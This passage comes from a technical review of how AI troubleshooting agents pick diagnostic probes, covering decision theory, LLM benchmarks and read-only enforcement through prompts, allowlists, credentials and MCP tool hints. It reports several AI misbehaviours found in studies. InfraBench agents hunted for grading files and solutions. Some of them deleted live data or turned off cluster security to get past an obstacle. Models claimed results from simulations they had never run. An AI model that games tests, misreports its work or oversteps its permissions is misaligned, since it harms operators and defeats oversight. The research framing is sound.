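Böttcher and Felder reach a similar result for medical tests. When a doctor will treat only if two tests are both positive, the order of the tests affects only the expected cost and harm, not the value of the information. A test should come first if it does little harm or is likely to end the testing, because the patient may then avoid the other test.

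The method of Heckerman and colleagues simplifies the calculation by assuming that the agent will make at most one more observation before it starts repairs, and it repeats the calculation after each step. This can make the agent stop investigating too early. For example, two logs might identify the cause when read together, even if neither would change the repair by itself. The one-step calculation would give each log a value of zero, so the agent would read neither.

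### Safe active diagnosis

Control engineers have studied how a controller can make a machine's faults detectable. They often model the machine as a discrete-event system, which moves between a limited number of states as events occur. Some events are observable, such as a door opening, while the faults are not. Hu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Active Prognosis and Diagnosis of Modular Discrete-Event Systems*, call a system diagnosable if an observer can detect every fault after a finite number of observable events. In active diagnosis, a controller blocks some events to make the system diagnosable.

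A controller whose only goal is to make faults diagnosable can achieve it by causing the fault. Bertrand, Fabre and colleagues (2014) give an example with two solutions in *Active diagnosis for probabilistic systems*. Always blocking one particular event makes the system diagnosable, but a fault is then certain to occur eventually. Blocking a different event also makes the system diagnosable and leaves it a chance of never failing. Bertrand and colleagues call the second solution safe active diagnosis and reject the first as unacceptable.

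A troubleshooting agent could make the same mistake. If it suspects that checkout fails under heavy load, it could remove all the uncertainty by adding load until checkout fails, but this would take down the service.

Without the safety requirement, active diagnosis is EXPTIME-complete, so the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the model. Bertrand and colleagues proved that the safe version is undecidable, so no algorithm can determine for every system whether a safe controller exists. The safe version becomes decidable if the controller bases its decisions only on the set of states the system could currently be in, but some systems need a controller that remembers more.

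Safe active diagnosis is also a weak guarantee, since it requires only a nonzero chance that the system never fails. *Diagnosis and Degradation Control for Probabilistic Systems* proposes two alternatives, described in its abstract as more realistic in many contexts. One scores each run by how long the system works before a fault, giving less weight to later periods, and requires a minimum average score. The other requires that, in the long run, the proportion of working runs that survive each step stay above a set threshold. Both are closer to what an operator wants because they limit how much the controller may degrade the system.

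In *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (Cao, Shu and Lin, 2023), the controller leaves the system alone until it is certain that a fault has occurred, and only then forces or blocks events to find out which fault it is. An agent can copy this by relying on telemetry until there is clear evidence of an incident. The method assumes that only one type of fault occurs and that a forced event happens before anything else can. Production systems often violate both assumptions; for example, customers' requests keep arriving while an agent's command runs.

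### Test signals that disturb as little as possible

Some faults don't show while a machine runs steadily. Control engineers can reveal them by adding a small extra input, called an auxiliary signal, and observing the response. They look for the weakest signal that still separates healthy from faulty behavior.

Suppose a healthy motor's response equals the test signal, a faulty motor's response is 80% of it, and any reading may be off by up to 1 unit. With a signal of u units, healthy readings lie between u − 1 and u + 1, and faulty readings lie between 0.8u − 1 and 0.8u + 1. These ranges don't overlap when 0.2u is greater than 2, so any signal above 10 units is guaranteed to show whether the motor is faulty. A much stronger signal would disturb the machine more without improving the diagnosis.

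*Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017) belongs to this line of work. *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (2024) describes how to design the input together with the observer, the program that estimates the machine's internal state from its outputs.

A troubleshooting agent has to decide how large an active test should be, as well as whether to run it. If it tests a slow process by giving it more processors, it should add just enough for a real improvement to stand out from normal variation in response times. Engineers can calculate the smallest sufficient test for a motor because they have equations for both the healthy and the faulty machine, but an agent usually has to estimate it from past telemetry.

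### Rare disasters

Harms with the same average can differ in important ways. A 5% chance of a 40-minute outage, a 0.1% chance of a 33-hour outage and a certain 2-minute outage all have an expected downtime of about 2 minutes. A rule based on expected downtime treats them as equal, although a shop might permanently lose many customers after a 33-hour outage.

One solution is to weight each minute more heavily in long outages. This works if someone can quantify the damage, which is difficult for harm such as the permanent loss of payment records. A limit on the probability of harm is more useful there, and it should be much stricter for permanent harm than for a short delay. The agent can first exclude any probe that exceeds the limit for permanent harm, then compare the others by their net value in minutes. The limit must be above zero, because no command is completely free of risk and a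 zero limit would prevent the agent from doing anything.

### Badly estimated risks

Even when a risk is hard to estimate, the agent often needs to know only whether it is above or below a break-even point. Suppose that every probe takes 1 minute and the restart has a probability q of causing a 40-minute outage. Querying the lock table before the restart is better if the expected outage of 40q minutes is longer than 1 minute, which is true when q is above 2.5%. An estimate of 5% could therefore be up to twice the true figure without changing the decision.

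When the estimated risk is close to the break-even point, the agent can use a pessimistic figure instead. If a team has restarted a service 20 times without an outage, the risk could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. At 14%, the expected loss from each restart would be 5.6 minutes instead of 2. *Active Fault Diagnosis for a Class of Nonlinear Uncertain Systems* (2021) takes a related "distributionally robust" approach, planning for the worst of a set of plausible probability distributions rather than a single estimate.

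Even if its risk estimates are correct on average, an agent that compares 50 commands will tend to pick one whose risk it has underestimated, because an underestimate makes a command look better. *Future Aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* points out that its 97.7% safety level applies to a point drawn at random, whereas an active learner selects its points.

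### The cost of delay

Avoiding a risky probe prolongs the outage if the safer alternatives take longer. The calculations above count a minute of probing as equal to a minute of full outage, which is right only if every payment is failing. If a fraction f of payments is failing, a minute of probing does as much harm as f minutes of full outage, so the break-even time per probe for the longer order of probes rises from 2 minutes to 2 / f minutes. If one payment in ten is failing, the agent should query the lock table before restarting an instance as long as each probe takes under 20 minutes.

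Serious incidents leave less time for caution. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study in which doctors considered hypothetical cases of HIV patients with possible tuberculosis. For stable hospital patients, the doctors' choices implied that they would treat without testing only if the probability of tuberculosis was above 97%. For unstable patients, this threshold fell to 23%, because failing to treat a patient who needed it would have worse consequences. The threshold for running a test also fell, from 8.2% to 0.08%.

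The same happens in the repair example if the right repair saves 180 minutes instead of 60. The range in which a 2-minute probe is worthwhile shifts from 7–67% to 2–44%. In a severe incident, the agent should therefore investigate weaker suspicions, but also be more willing to repair without another probe.

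## How well language-model agents choose probes in tests

An agent that ranks diagnostic probes by value has to list the possible causes, predict what each probe would show under each cause, and estimate the harm each probe could do. Researchers have tested language models on parts of this job. Some test whether a model asks informative questions, usually in guessing games where a bad question only wastes a turn. Others give an agent a broken computer system and record which commands it runs.

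### Calculating information gain with a language model

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, wrote a program that helps a language model play Twenty Questions by calculating the expected information gain of each question. The program repeats five steps:

1. It asks the model for a varied batch of possible answers, such as the names of celebrities, and discards any that contradict the replies so far. It treats the rest as equally likely.
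2. It asks the model to propose several questions.
3. For each question, it takes the model's probability of a "yes" under each possible answer and uses these to calculate the gain.
4. It asks the question with the largest gain.
5. It adds the reply to the history and starts again.

Step 3 uses the calculation for noisy probes, which is the entropy of the reply minus the average entropy of the reply once the answer is known. In the paper's illustration, the player already knows that the person is male and was born in the 20th century. "Is this person European?" scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01, because even someone who knew the person's identity could only guess at the reply. Scoring by the entropy of the reply alone would rate the two questions almost equally. A troubleshooting agent would make the same mistake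 if it chose to read a metric that fluctuates for unrelated reasons.

Choudhury and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, on animals, celebrities and everyday things. The program raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over asking the model for its next question. They also removed parts of the program to see which mattered. The table gives GPT-4o's results on 100 animals.

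| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Animals identified |
|---|---|
| Simply asked for the next question | 45% |
| Reasoned in writing before each question | 62% |
| Picked from the program's list of questions by its own judgment | 70% |
| Program calculated the gain but kept contradicted answers | 25% |
| Full program | 93% |

When the list of candidate answers was bad, calculating information gain from it was worse than not calculating it. Choudhury and colleagues found that models often proposed answers that earlier replies had ruled out, and did so more often as the game went on. This supports using a separate check to remove contradicted causes, rather than relying on the model's memory of the conversation.

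Treating the remaining answers as equally likely works in a guessing game but would be risky in production. In the checkout example, the probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would all become 0.25. The restart would then gain 1.5 bits and the configuration history 0.81, so the restart's lead would grow from 0.19 bits to 0.69. An agent that subtracted the restart's 2 minutes of expected outage would choose the restart if it valued a bit at more than 2.9 minutes of outage, compared with 10.8 minutes under the original probabilities. Past incidents usually give a rough idea of which causes are common, and the agent should use it.

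### Training the skill into the model

BED-LLM is slow because it queries the model about every combination of question and possible answer. Two groups have instead trained models with expected information gain as the reward, so that the models learn to ask good questions without calculating it each time.

In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on Twenty Questions, rewarding each question for its information gain and for leading to a correct guess within three turns. The smaller model's success rate more than doubled, while the larger one's rose by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. The trained models beat BED-LLM in two of four comparisons and cost less than 4% as much per game.

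In that method, the model in training also supplies the list of possible answers and the probabilities of each reply, so gaps in its knowledge affect the reward. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) avoided this by calculating the reward from a fixed list of 200 animals and using GPT-5 to judge the answer to each question for each animal. They trained a small Gemma 4 model to reason in writing before each question. The trained model outperformed both BED-LLM and Hartmann and colleagues' method in most categories, and took 39 seconds per game compared with 2,376 for BED-LLM. Without the training, reasoning before each question lowered the model's success rate in every category.

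Kriz and colleagues also trained a model on guessing games about diseases and tested it on simulated medical interviews. Its questions led to the correct diagnosis in 90 of 95 dermatology cases, up from 86 before training, and in 83 of 92 cases from other specialties, up from 78. The skill seems to carry over to a more realistic task, but nine more correct diagnoses out of 187 cases are too few to be sure.

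In another experiment, they trained a model on a list of 100 mammals and then tested it on animals of all kinds. During training, asking whether the animal was a mammal earned no reward, because every animal on the list was one. The trained model did worse on non-mammals than the untrained model, and worse even on mammals than a model trained on a mixed list. Training a troubleshooting agent only on recorded faults could similarly teach it to skip the probes that would reveal a new kind of fault.

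Training can also make a model less likely to choose each step only for its immediate gain. Kriz and colleagues set up a diagnosis task in which one piece of information is useless by itself but makes later ones useful. A model rewarded for its gain over two steps learned to ask for that information first, and it identified the disease much more often than a model rewarded for its gain over one step. An agent faces the same situation when two logs identify the cause only if they are read together.

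### Comparing a model's beliefs with exact ones

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether models can update probabilities correctly without a program like BED-LLM. They invented worlds with eight classes of fictional protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gave the model the starting probabilities, the exact rules linking each class to the results, and the results so far. The researchers then compared the model's probabilities with the exact ones from Bayes' rule.

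By the end, models that had to answer without reasoning first gave the correct class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than an exact Bayesian agent did. With reasoning, newer models came close to the Bayesian agent, and Gemma-4-31B matched it throughout.

A harder version of the task required numerical simulation. Models identified this need, but when they couldn't run code, they either made crude approximations or reported results from simulations they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the exact agent. A troubleshooting agent should therefore calculate its probabilities in code, and reviewers should check that the code ran.

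Filbry and colleagues conclude that modern reasoning models may no longer need the strict structure of BED-LLM. Kriz and colleagues found that reasoning made an untrained model worse, which seems to conflict with that conclusion, but they used a much smaller model and measured how well it chose questions, which is a different skill from updating probabilities. The protein task also supplied the probability of every result under every class, which an agent in production usually has to estimate.

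When the same researchers asked models about related events in separate conversations, the stated probabilities broke basic rules, such as adding up to 100%, in more than half the cases in most sets. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's probabilities broke the rules in 10% of cases and Gemma-4-31B's in one case out of 30. If several agents work on an incident, or one agent works across several sessions, they should pass on a written table of probabilities instead of estimating them again.

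### SURE-Act: choosing between looking and acting

In Twenty Questions, no question can break anything. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, studied a choice closer to the one a troubleshooting agent faces. Their system, SURE-Act, is a small language model that steers a larger one through ToolSandbox, a benchmark in which agents use simulated software tools on behalf of a user. It can choose among four kinds of action:

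- **Ask** the user for missing information.
- **Search** for information without changing the environment.
- **Act reversibly**, making a change that the agent can undo.
- **Commit irreversibly**, making a change that nobody can undo.

The larger model then writes the actual question or command. SURE-Act scores each kind of action by its predicted utility:

utility = P(success) − λ × cost − η × P(critical error)

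Each type of interaction has a fixed cost. A critical error is an irreversible action that the environment accepted without the required authorization. The weights λ and η set how much the cost and critical errors count against success, and Liu and colleagues set both to 1.

Suppose that searching first has an 80% chance of success, a cost of 0.15 and a 2% chance of a critical error, while committing immediately has an 85% chance of success, a cost of 0.05 and a 20% chance of a critical error. If the weight on critical errors is η = 1, searching scores higher, 0.63 to 0.60. If η = 0.5, committing scores higher, 0.70 to 0.64. Even η = 1 is far too lenient for an action that could delete payment records, because a critical error then lowers the score no more than a failed task does.

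Ordinary logs cannot provide the training data for SURE-Act, because they record only what happened after the action the agent took. Liu and colleagues therefore copied the whole environment at 1,036 decision points. In each copy, they forced the agent to take one kind of action for a single turn, let it finish the task freely, and recorded the success, the cost and any critical error. The resulting 3,115 outcomes let SURE-Act learn from several alternatives at the same point.

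SURE-Act improved the benchmark's overall score by 0.034 with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On 89 task families absent from its training, the gains were 0.058, 0.022 and 0.025 with models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. For scale, the system scored about 0.45 in one comparison. The gains are uncertain because the confidence intervals for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models include zero when the analysis accounts for similarities among tasks in the same family.

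The gains also depended on limiting how often SURE-Act intervened. If it proposes the same kind of action three times in a row, it hands control back to the larger model for the rest of the task. Without this rule, it intervened at 93% of decision points and lowered the score by 0.071. A much simpler controller, which always imposed the same action and intervened about as rarely as SURE-Act did with the rule, raised the score by 0.008. The difference between this gain and SURE-Act's was too small to establish that the learned choice of action helped.

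The system did not make the agent safer. The rate of critical errors rose by 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points in every evaluation of the full system that reported them. Liu and colleagues describe the result as one about competence, not safety.

### Why read-only searches led to critical errors

The training data appear to show that searching is the most dangerous of the four actions.

| Forced action | Outcomes recorded | Critical-error rate |
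|---|---|---|
| Ask | 1,028 | 4.3% |
| Search | 1,008 | 4.8% |
| Act reversibly | 861 | 3.4% |
| Commit irreversibly | 218 | 3.7% |

A search changes nothing, but its rate of unauthorized irreversible actions is above zero because the rate covers the whole episode. After the one forced search, the agent could take any action, including an irreversible one without permission. The four rates also come from different sets of decision points, since irreversible actions were possible at only about a fifth of the points. For both reasons, the table cannot be used to rank the actions by danger.

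The whole-episode rate is still useful for deciding whether to deploy an agent, because a harmless probe can lead the agent to make a harmful repair. To measure the probe's own effect, a designer has to compare the copied environment just before and just after the forced turn. Recording harm from the probe separately from harm caused later would stop the agent from learning to avoid safe probes because of what it did afterward.

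SURE-Act also often made a change when a read-only search would have been better. Liu and colleagues examined 53 decisions in which a read-only search had turned out best, and SURE-Act had chosen a reversible change in all 53. When both options were available, the descriptions it used to score them differed by a single token. Telling it which tools make changes did not help.

Always searching avoided the worst action more often than SURE-Act did. Where at least three actions were possible and one was clearly worst, searching was the worst action 10.3% of the time on familiar tasks and 4.8% on new ones, while SURE-Act chose the worst action 13.5% and 8.7% of the time. This is some support for making read-only probes an agent's default, though the tasks were not incidents and the data are noisy. When Liu and colleagues repeated the labeling three times, the action labeled best changed at 345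 of 725 decision points.

### What agents do in a live cluster

The SREGym benchmark tests troubleshooting directly, with 90 problems in a running Kubernetes cluster. Clark and colleagues used it to test Stratus, an agent built for operations work, and two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Each agent attempted every problem three times in a quiet cluster and three times in a noisy one, which had brief, unrelated disturbances such as a container crashing and recovering. Each cell in the table gives the quiet-cluster figure first, then the noisy-cluster figure.

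| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Read commands before the first write | Reads per write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5%, 51.5% | 22.7, 24.2 | 5.5, 8.6 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4%, 38.1% | 24.8, 27.6 | 8.4, 8.9 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6%, 62.6% | 21.3, 23.9 | 13.5, 14.5 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0%, 59.3% | 18.9, 21.2 | 7.9, 8.1 |

The number of reads an agent runs is a poor measure of how well it chooses probes. All the agents looked for a long time before they changed anything, but Stratus with Kimi K2.5, which ran the most reads before its first change, had the lowest diagnosis rate. About 87% of all the reads came from two commands, one that lists the state of objects in the cluster and one that prints a container's log.

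The division into reads and writes is also misleading, because Clark and colleagues classified commands by name. About 31% of Codex's "writes" in the quiet cluster were probes, with 19% starting a temporary container, typically to test the network from inside the cluster, and 12% opening a connection to a service to query it directly. In addition, 7% of its "reads" ran a command inside an existing container, where a command can delete files as well as print them.

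Counting the temporary containers and connections as reads would raise Codex's ratio from 7.9 to about 12 reads per write. Leaving them as writes and also counting every command run inside a container as a write would lower it to less than 5. The ratio is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent is reckless or safe.

These models are no longer the strongest available. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 12 infrastructure tasks, such as recovering a database and removing a crashed machine from a cluster. Both models ran in Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 52.6% on average and Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2%, though Fable 5 completed only 77.8% of its attempts perfectly. The tasks differ from SREGym's, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but current agents would probably diagnose more of SREGym's problems than the agents in the table did.

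### Fixing on the first anomaly

The most common reasoning failure in SREGym was treating the first plausible anomaly as the cause. In one problem, the front end of an online shop was missing a setting. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the front end in any run. Stratus blamed a low memory limit on another component, and Claude Code blamed an anomaly in the tracing system. Both anomalies were real, but neither had caused the failure.

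Agents sometimes kept their first explanation even after they had seen the right one. In another problem, a database had an invalid password, so a service that depended on it crashed. Agents often blamed a lack of memory, even though they had seen that a basic network connection to the database succeeded while the application's connection failed, which suggests a login problem. In one run, the agent mentioned the password command several times as a possible cause and still settled on memory.

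Expected information gain can help explain this failure. An agent that is 60% sure of one of two causes has 0.97 bits of uncertainty, so a probe that separates them is worth running. If it is 95% sure, only 0.29 bits remain, and few probes seem worth running. An overconfident agent will therefore stop probing even if it scores each probe perfectly. BED-LLM's first step addresses this by making the model list several alternatives before it chooses a question.

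A wrong diagnosis can also lead to more changes in the system. In the quiet cluster, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, which can undo a failed fix and try again, averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Hard faults probably account for some of the difference. In the noisy cluster, the average was about 1.6 in both cases, but the agent often ran out of time there.

Agents struggled most with faults below the application or spread across several components. In the quiet cluster, they correctly diagnosed 15% to 39% of 13 problems of kinds that earlier benchmarks lacked, and 42% to 77% of 34 problems taken from those benchmarks. In one of the new problems, a setting made programs reclaim memory far too often while the cluster had too little spare capacity. An agent noticed a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two services and concluded that someone had added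 an artificial network delay. It proposed removing a network rule that did not exist and never checked the memory setting.

The agents showed a similar gap when Clark and colleagues made reads from one machine's disk fail intermittently, which crashed the databases on that machine with input/output errors. In nine runs in the quiet cluster, three each for Stratus, Claude Code and Codex, no diagnosis scored above 0.22 out of 1 and none identified the type of fault. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or poor error handling in the application. No agent proposed checking the kernel log or the disk's health data, which are standard steps for a human engineer.

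This is a failure to list a cause, so better scoring of probes would not have fixed it. The most useful probe, a disk check, is also awkward to run in Kubernetes. An agent usually has to start a privileged container on the machine to read its kernel log, and starting that container would have counted as a write.

### What the tests record about side effects

A benchmark can measure the harm from probes only if the system responds to them. Cloud-OpsBench, another 2026 benchmark of cloud diagnosis, gives agents recorded snapshots of a failing system instead of a live one. Every agent sees the same evidence, which makes results easy to repeat. But a recording cannot slow down, lock a table or lose data, so a disruptive probe looks as safe as a gentle one. Clark and colleagues object that snapshots also remove the need to run probes and watch how the system reacts, which is much of the skill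 that a test should measure.

An agent can cause real side effects in SREGym's live cluster, but these mostly don't affect its score. The benchmark checks whether the diagnosis is right and whether the system is healthy after the agent finishes. An agent could interrupt every user for several minutes during its investigation and still receive full marks if the service recovered.

InfraBench goes further by auditing the commands that agents ran. Gao and colleagues tested 18 combinations of agent and model, including Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and Fable 5, and gave the agents full administrator rights. A language model then reviewed the logs for seven kinds of dangerous action. Of 16,511 recorded commands, the audit flagged 27, or 0.16%. In 22 of these, an agent was looking for the test's own grading files or solutions, which is a form of cheating but did not damage the infrastructure. Of the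 other five, three destroyed data, for example by deleting a live database replica, and two turned off a security system across a whole cluster to get around one obstacle.

Five in 16,511 would be an impressively low rate, but the audit probably missed many harmful commands:

- Logs existed for only 515 of the 648 scheduled attempts. For one of the Gemini models, just one attempt in 36 had a log.
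- Gao and colleagues kept a record of the flagged commands but not of everything the reviewer had cleared, so an unflagged command may never have had a review.
- The seven categories include destroyed files, unsafe restarts and network disruption. They do not include added load, lost evidence or exposed private data.

The benchmark's database recovery task gives the clearest sign that the audit missed harm. The agent has to restore data from a SQLite database whose most recent changes are in a separate file, the write-ahead log. Opening the database can trigger SQLite's automatic housekeeping, which may discard the records the agent needs, so the safe first step is to copy the files. Thirteen of the 18 combinations opened the database before copying the files in at least one attempt, but the audit flagged dangerous actions, other than looking for grading files, in only four. At least nine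 combinations therefore destroyed evidence without such a flag.

Opening the database looked like a read-only probe to the agent, and nothing in the command's name suggested otherwise. Stronger models handled the task better. Five combinations, including those with Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, averaged a perfect score, and these are presumably the five that avoided the mistake. Models can evidently learn to protect evidence, but many still fail to when they choose commands freely.

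InfraBench also checks what agents leave behind. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again and 80.9% of those on whether the repair would survive a restart or similar event, but only 38.9% of the cleanup checks, which look for leftover incident records, old settings and remains of earlier software.

The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks, so it shows that agents were weak on those tasks but does not establish a general rate. In one task, agents had to close an incident record after fixing a data-sharing service, and they passed 1 of 54 checks. In the other, which involved a job scheduler, they passed 188 of 432.

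It is also only indirect evidence about probing, because the checks mostly cover what the incident left behind, not what the agent added while investigating. An agent that turns on detailed logging or starts a temporary container for a test has to remember to reverse the change. A benchmark could test whether it does by recording the system's settings, processes and files before the first probe and comparing them with the final state, ignoring the intended repair.

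## Read-only policies: how they are enforced and what they miss

A read-only policy is a simple way to limit the harm from diagnostic probes. It lets the agent run probes that only read data, and it forbids all other actions or requires a person to approve them. A company can enforce the policy by instructing the model, checking its commands against a list, giving it credentials that don't permit writes, or relying on labels that describe what each tool does. Most deployments combine several of these methods, because each fails in a different way.

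### Instructions to the model

The easiest way to enforce a read-only policy is to write in the prompt that the agent must not change anything. Instructions can also express rules that are hard to code, such as "take no heap dumps while checkout is busy". *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for Kiro, an AI coding tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The agent's configuration includes a text file of operational rules, which engineers write and review like code.

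A read-only instruction works only if the model follows it and recognizes which commands would violate it. The InfraBench agents that opened a SQLite database before copying its files could have done so even under such an instruction, because opening the database looked like a read. A model may also lose track of the instruction during a long investigation.

*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin et al., 2026) advises developers not to rely on an agent to enforce physical safety limits. The team runs agents at an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory, where a wrong command can damage an instrument. In one of their systems, ordinary code sends each request to one of five specialist agents, and each agent has only the tools for its job. The agent that moves motors cannot overwrite files, whatever its prompt contains, because it has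 no tool for doing so.

### Lists of allowed commands

Software can also check each command before it reaches production. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AOI*, divide the work among three agents. An Observer plans the investigation, a Probe Agent gathers evidence, and an Executor makes changes. The Probe Agent may query databases and read logs and files, but it may not write, delete or change the structure of a database. It works in four steps:

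1. It writes a script to answer the Observer's question.
2. It checks the whole script for safety.
3. If the script fails the check, it rejects the script and requests a revision.
4. If the script passes, it runs the commands one at a time in read-only mode and stores the results. If a command returns an error, it logs the error and continues.

This division lets the Observer ask for more evidence without giving the Probe Agent any power to change the system. This protection depends heavily on the safety check, which the algorithm includes as a single step without specifying how it works. In simulated incidents, removing AOI's safety verifier lowered the success rate from 94.2% to 92.0% and raised the average time to resolve an incident from 22.1 to 24.3 minutes. So the verifier didn't slow the system down overall, but the comparison doesn't measure how many harmful commands the verifier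 stopped.

A check that judges commands by name can easily miss hidden writes such as PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN ANALYZE. Microsoft programs its Azure SRE Agent to refuse all "delete" and "remove" commands and every command for Key Vault, which stores passwords and encryption keys. The Key Vault ban is useful because reading a password can cause harm even though it changes nothing. But the ban on deleting doesn't cover commands that overwrite a good setting with a bad one, so for those Microsoft has to rely on the agent's permissions and human approval.

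Carlesso and Medrano Llamas explain that Google's agent chooses from strictly typed tools, which accept only defined kinds of input, so Google doesn't have to judge free-form scripts. A tool that restarts a task can't also delete a file. Each tool has a risk rating, such as safe, reversible or destructive, and the system flags high-risk actions for stricter review. A separate policy layer then checks whether the action is acceptable at that moment. It might forbid global restarts during peak traffic.

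The drawback is that an agent can't run a probe unless someone has written a tool for it. In the SREGym test with a failing disk, an agent limited to tools for listing objects and reading container logs could not have checked the disk, even if it had suspected the right cause.

### Credentials that cannot write

Having the production system itself reject changes is more reliable. If the agent's database account lacks permission to delete rows, running EXPLAIN ANALYZE on a deletion returns an error. This works even if the model has misunderstood the command or someone has tricked it.

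The Azure SRE Agent has read-only access by default. A customer can grant it write access to a single resource, a group of resources or a whole subscription. The Kiro agent also uses read-only credentials for its AWS accounts. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that agents at Google have their own identities and receive permissions only when they need them. An agent that used an engineer's credentials could do everything the engineer could, so one bad prompt might take down systems around the world.

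Permissions usually separate reading from writing, but not reads that use few resources from reads that use many. An account that can read the payments table can also run a query that slows every payment, or copy customers' personal data. Strict permissions may also block useful probes. Taking a heap dump, for instance, usually requires the right to attach to a process and write a file.

Credentials also protect only the systems they apply to. The Kiro agent connects to ticket queues, deployment pipelines, code review and Slack as well as AWS, so each of these needs its own limits. Du and colleagues describe a similar gap in a server that runs experiments at Argonne. The server lets an agent read instruments during a scan but rejects any change until the scan ends. It can't stop changes made by another route, such as an operator's manual command.

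### Labels on tools

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an AI application discover and call tools on separate programs called servers. A tool's author can attach labels, called hints or annotations, that describe the tool's behavior. *Class ToolAnnotations*, in MCP's developer documentation, defines the two hints most relevant to a read-only policy.

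| Hint | Meaning when true | Value to assume if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| Destructive | The tool may make destructive changes as well as additions | True |

An application should therefore assume that an unlabeled tool might destroy data. By definition, a "read-only" tool doesn't create, update or delete data, but it may use computing resources. A tool that runs Redis's KEYS command could correctly carry the read-only hint, even though it might block every payment while it runs.

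A hint is a claim by the tool's author. The protocol doesn't check it against the tool's code, so the hint can be wrong if the author made a mistake, lied, or changed the code without updating it. A Model Context Protocol (2026) post on annotations warns that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. It tells developers not to trust hints from untrusted servers, and to use sandboxes or network controls where they need a guarantee. Google's risk ratings deserve more trust because Google can review its own tools, but the ratings can still be wrong or out of date.

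Accurate labels can also leave out what an agent needs to know. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that developers disclose unusually high resource use as well as changes to data. The standard hints don't cover resource use, how to undo an action, or how to check whether a call that timed out took effect. An agent that retries a restart after a timeout may therefore restart the service twice.

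In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) found that 26.0% of 98,291 tools from 4,838 remote servers in the official MCP registry had no annotation. A single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and annotated all of its own. Among the remaining tools, 47.2% had no annotation. Only 3.1% of all the tools were annotated as able to make destructive changes.

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from those that users install on their own computers. Only 195 started. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no annotation, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked sample of well-known servers. Each server with tools annotated either all of them or none. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools.

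| Sample | Tools | Share with no annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Remote servers (Trofimov and Novikov) | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Random sample of locally installed servers (Afsar) | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* | 1,856 | 82.5% |

The samples cover different kinds of servers, so no single figure describes all MCP tools. But in each sample, an application that followed the cautious defaults would have to block or question at least a quarter of the tools, including many harmless ones.

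*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub that call MCP tools. Of these, 77.2% let users choose which servers or tools to enable, but only 37.2% asked for approval before running a tool, and 20.0% had neither control. Most of the applications studied were AI assistants rather than troubleshooting agents.

This is a problem when a tool's developers expect the application to ask for approval. Du and colleagues left approval out of one of Argonne's tool servers so that each application could handle it in its own way. They warn that an application without an approval step will operate the hardware with no human review.

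### What the policy costs in the checkout example

Suppose the checkout agent may only read the configuration history and query the lock table. The policy forbids the restart because it changes the service, and the heap dump because it pauses a process and copies card numbers. The agent finds the cause in 70% of incidents. In the other 30%, the cause could still be a memory leak or a faulty node, with the leak twice as likely. That leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty, which the agent has no permitted way to reduce.

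Averaged over all incidents, 0.3 × 0.918 = 0.275 of the original 1.846 bits of uncertainty remain, so the two permitted probes remove 85% of it. If the policy allowed heap dumps, the agent could identify all four causes without an active test. Whether the policy counts heap dumps as read-only therefore matters more here than whether it allows restarts.

When the cause is unknown, the best plan is to try the repair for a leak first, which is wrong one time in three. If each repair takes R minutes, not knowing the cause adds an average of R / 3 minutes. As before, a heap dump adds about 4 minutes and the restart 17.

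| Time per repair (minutes) | Average delay from not knowing the cause | Net saving from a heap dump | Net saving from a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | −0.7 | −13.7 |
| 30 | 10 | 6 | −7 |
| 60 | 20 | 16 | 3 |

With 10-minute repairs, the policy adds no time, because neither of the forbidden probes is worth running. With 60-minute repairs, it adds 16 minutes in the unresolved incidents, or about 5 minutes per incident overall. Almost all of that added time comes from banning the heap dump.

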